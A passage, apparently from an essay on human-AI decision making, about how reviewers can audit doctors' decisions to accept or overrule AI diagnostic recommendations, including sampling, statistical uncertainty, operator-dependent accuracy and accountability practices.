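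A random sample of 100 acceptances would turn up about three of those 30 errors. Reviewers could find more by starting with the cases in which the doctor first disagreed with the system but then accepted its recommendation. These cases are also the most instructive, because doctors who learn that their first opinions were often right have good reason to stand by them in future.

One doctor's overrides will often be too few to show whether that doctor should overrule the system more or less often. If 24 of 40 overrides are correct, for example, the doctor's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 74 percent. Combining the results of a whole department would give a clearer answer, especially if reviewers separated them by type of patient.

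The review may also show that the mistake began with the user. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent depending on the operator. An operator at the bottom of that range needs to learn to take better images, and might otherwise blame the software for errors that don't occur when a colleague uses it.

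Reviewers can't always check a decision against its outcome. A biopsy can show whether a doctor was right to reject an AI's all-clear, but if the doctor accepts the all-clear and orders no biopsy, the answer may not emerge for years. Similarly, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail, no one can see what the defendant would have done if released. When there is no biopsy, reviewers could ask a second doctor to judge the original evidence without seeing the AI's answer or the first doctor's.

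Research on accountability suggests that, before such reviews, staff should know that reviewers may ask about any decision, including one to accept the system's recommendation. It also suggests that reviewers should ask for the reasons before revealing their own opinion. If managers used the same records to rank staff by how often they overrule the system, the safest choice for staff would be to stop overruling it.
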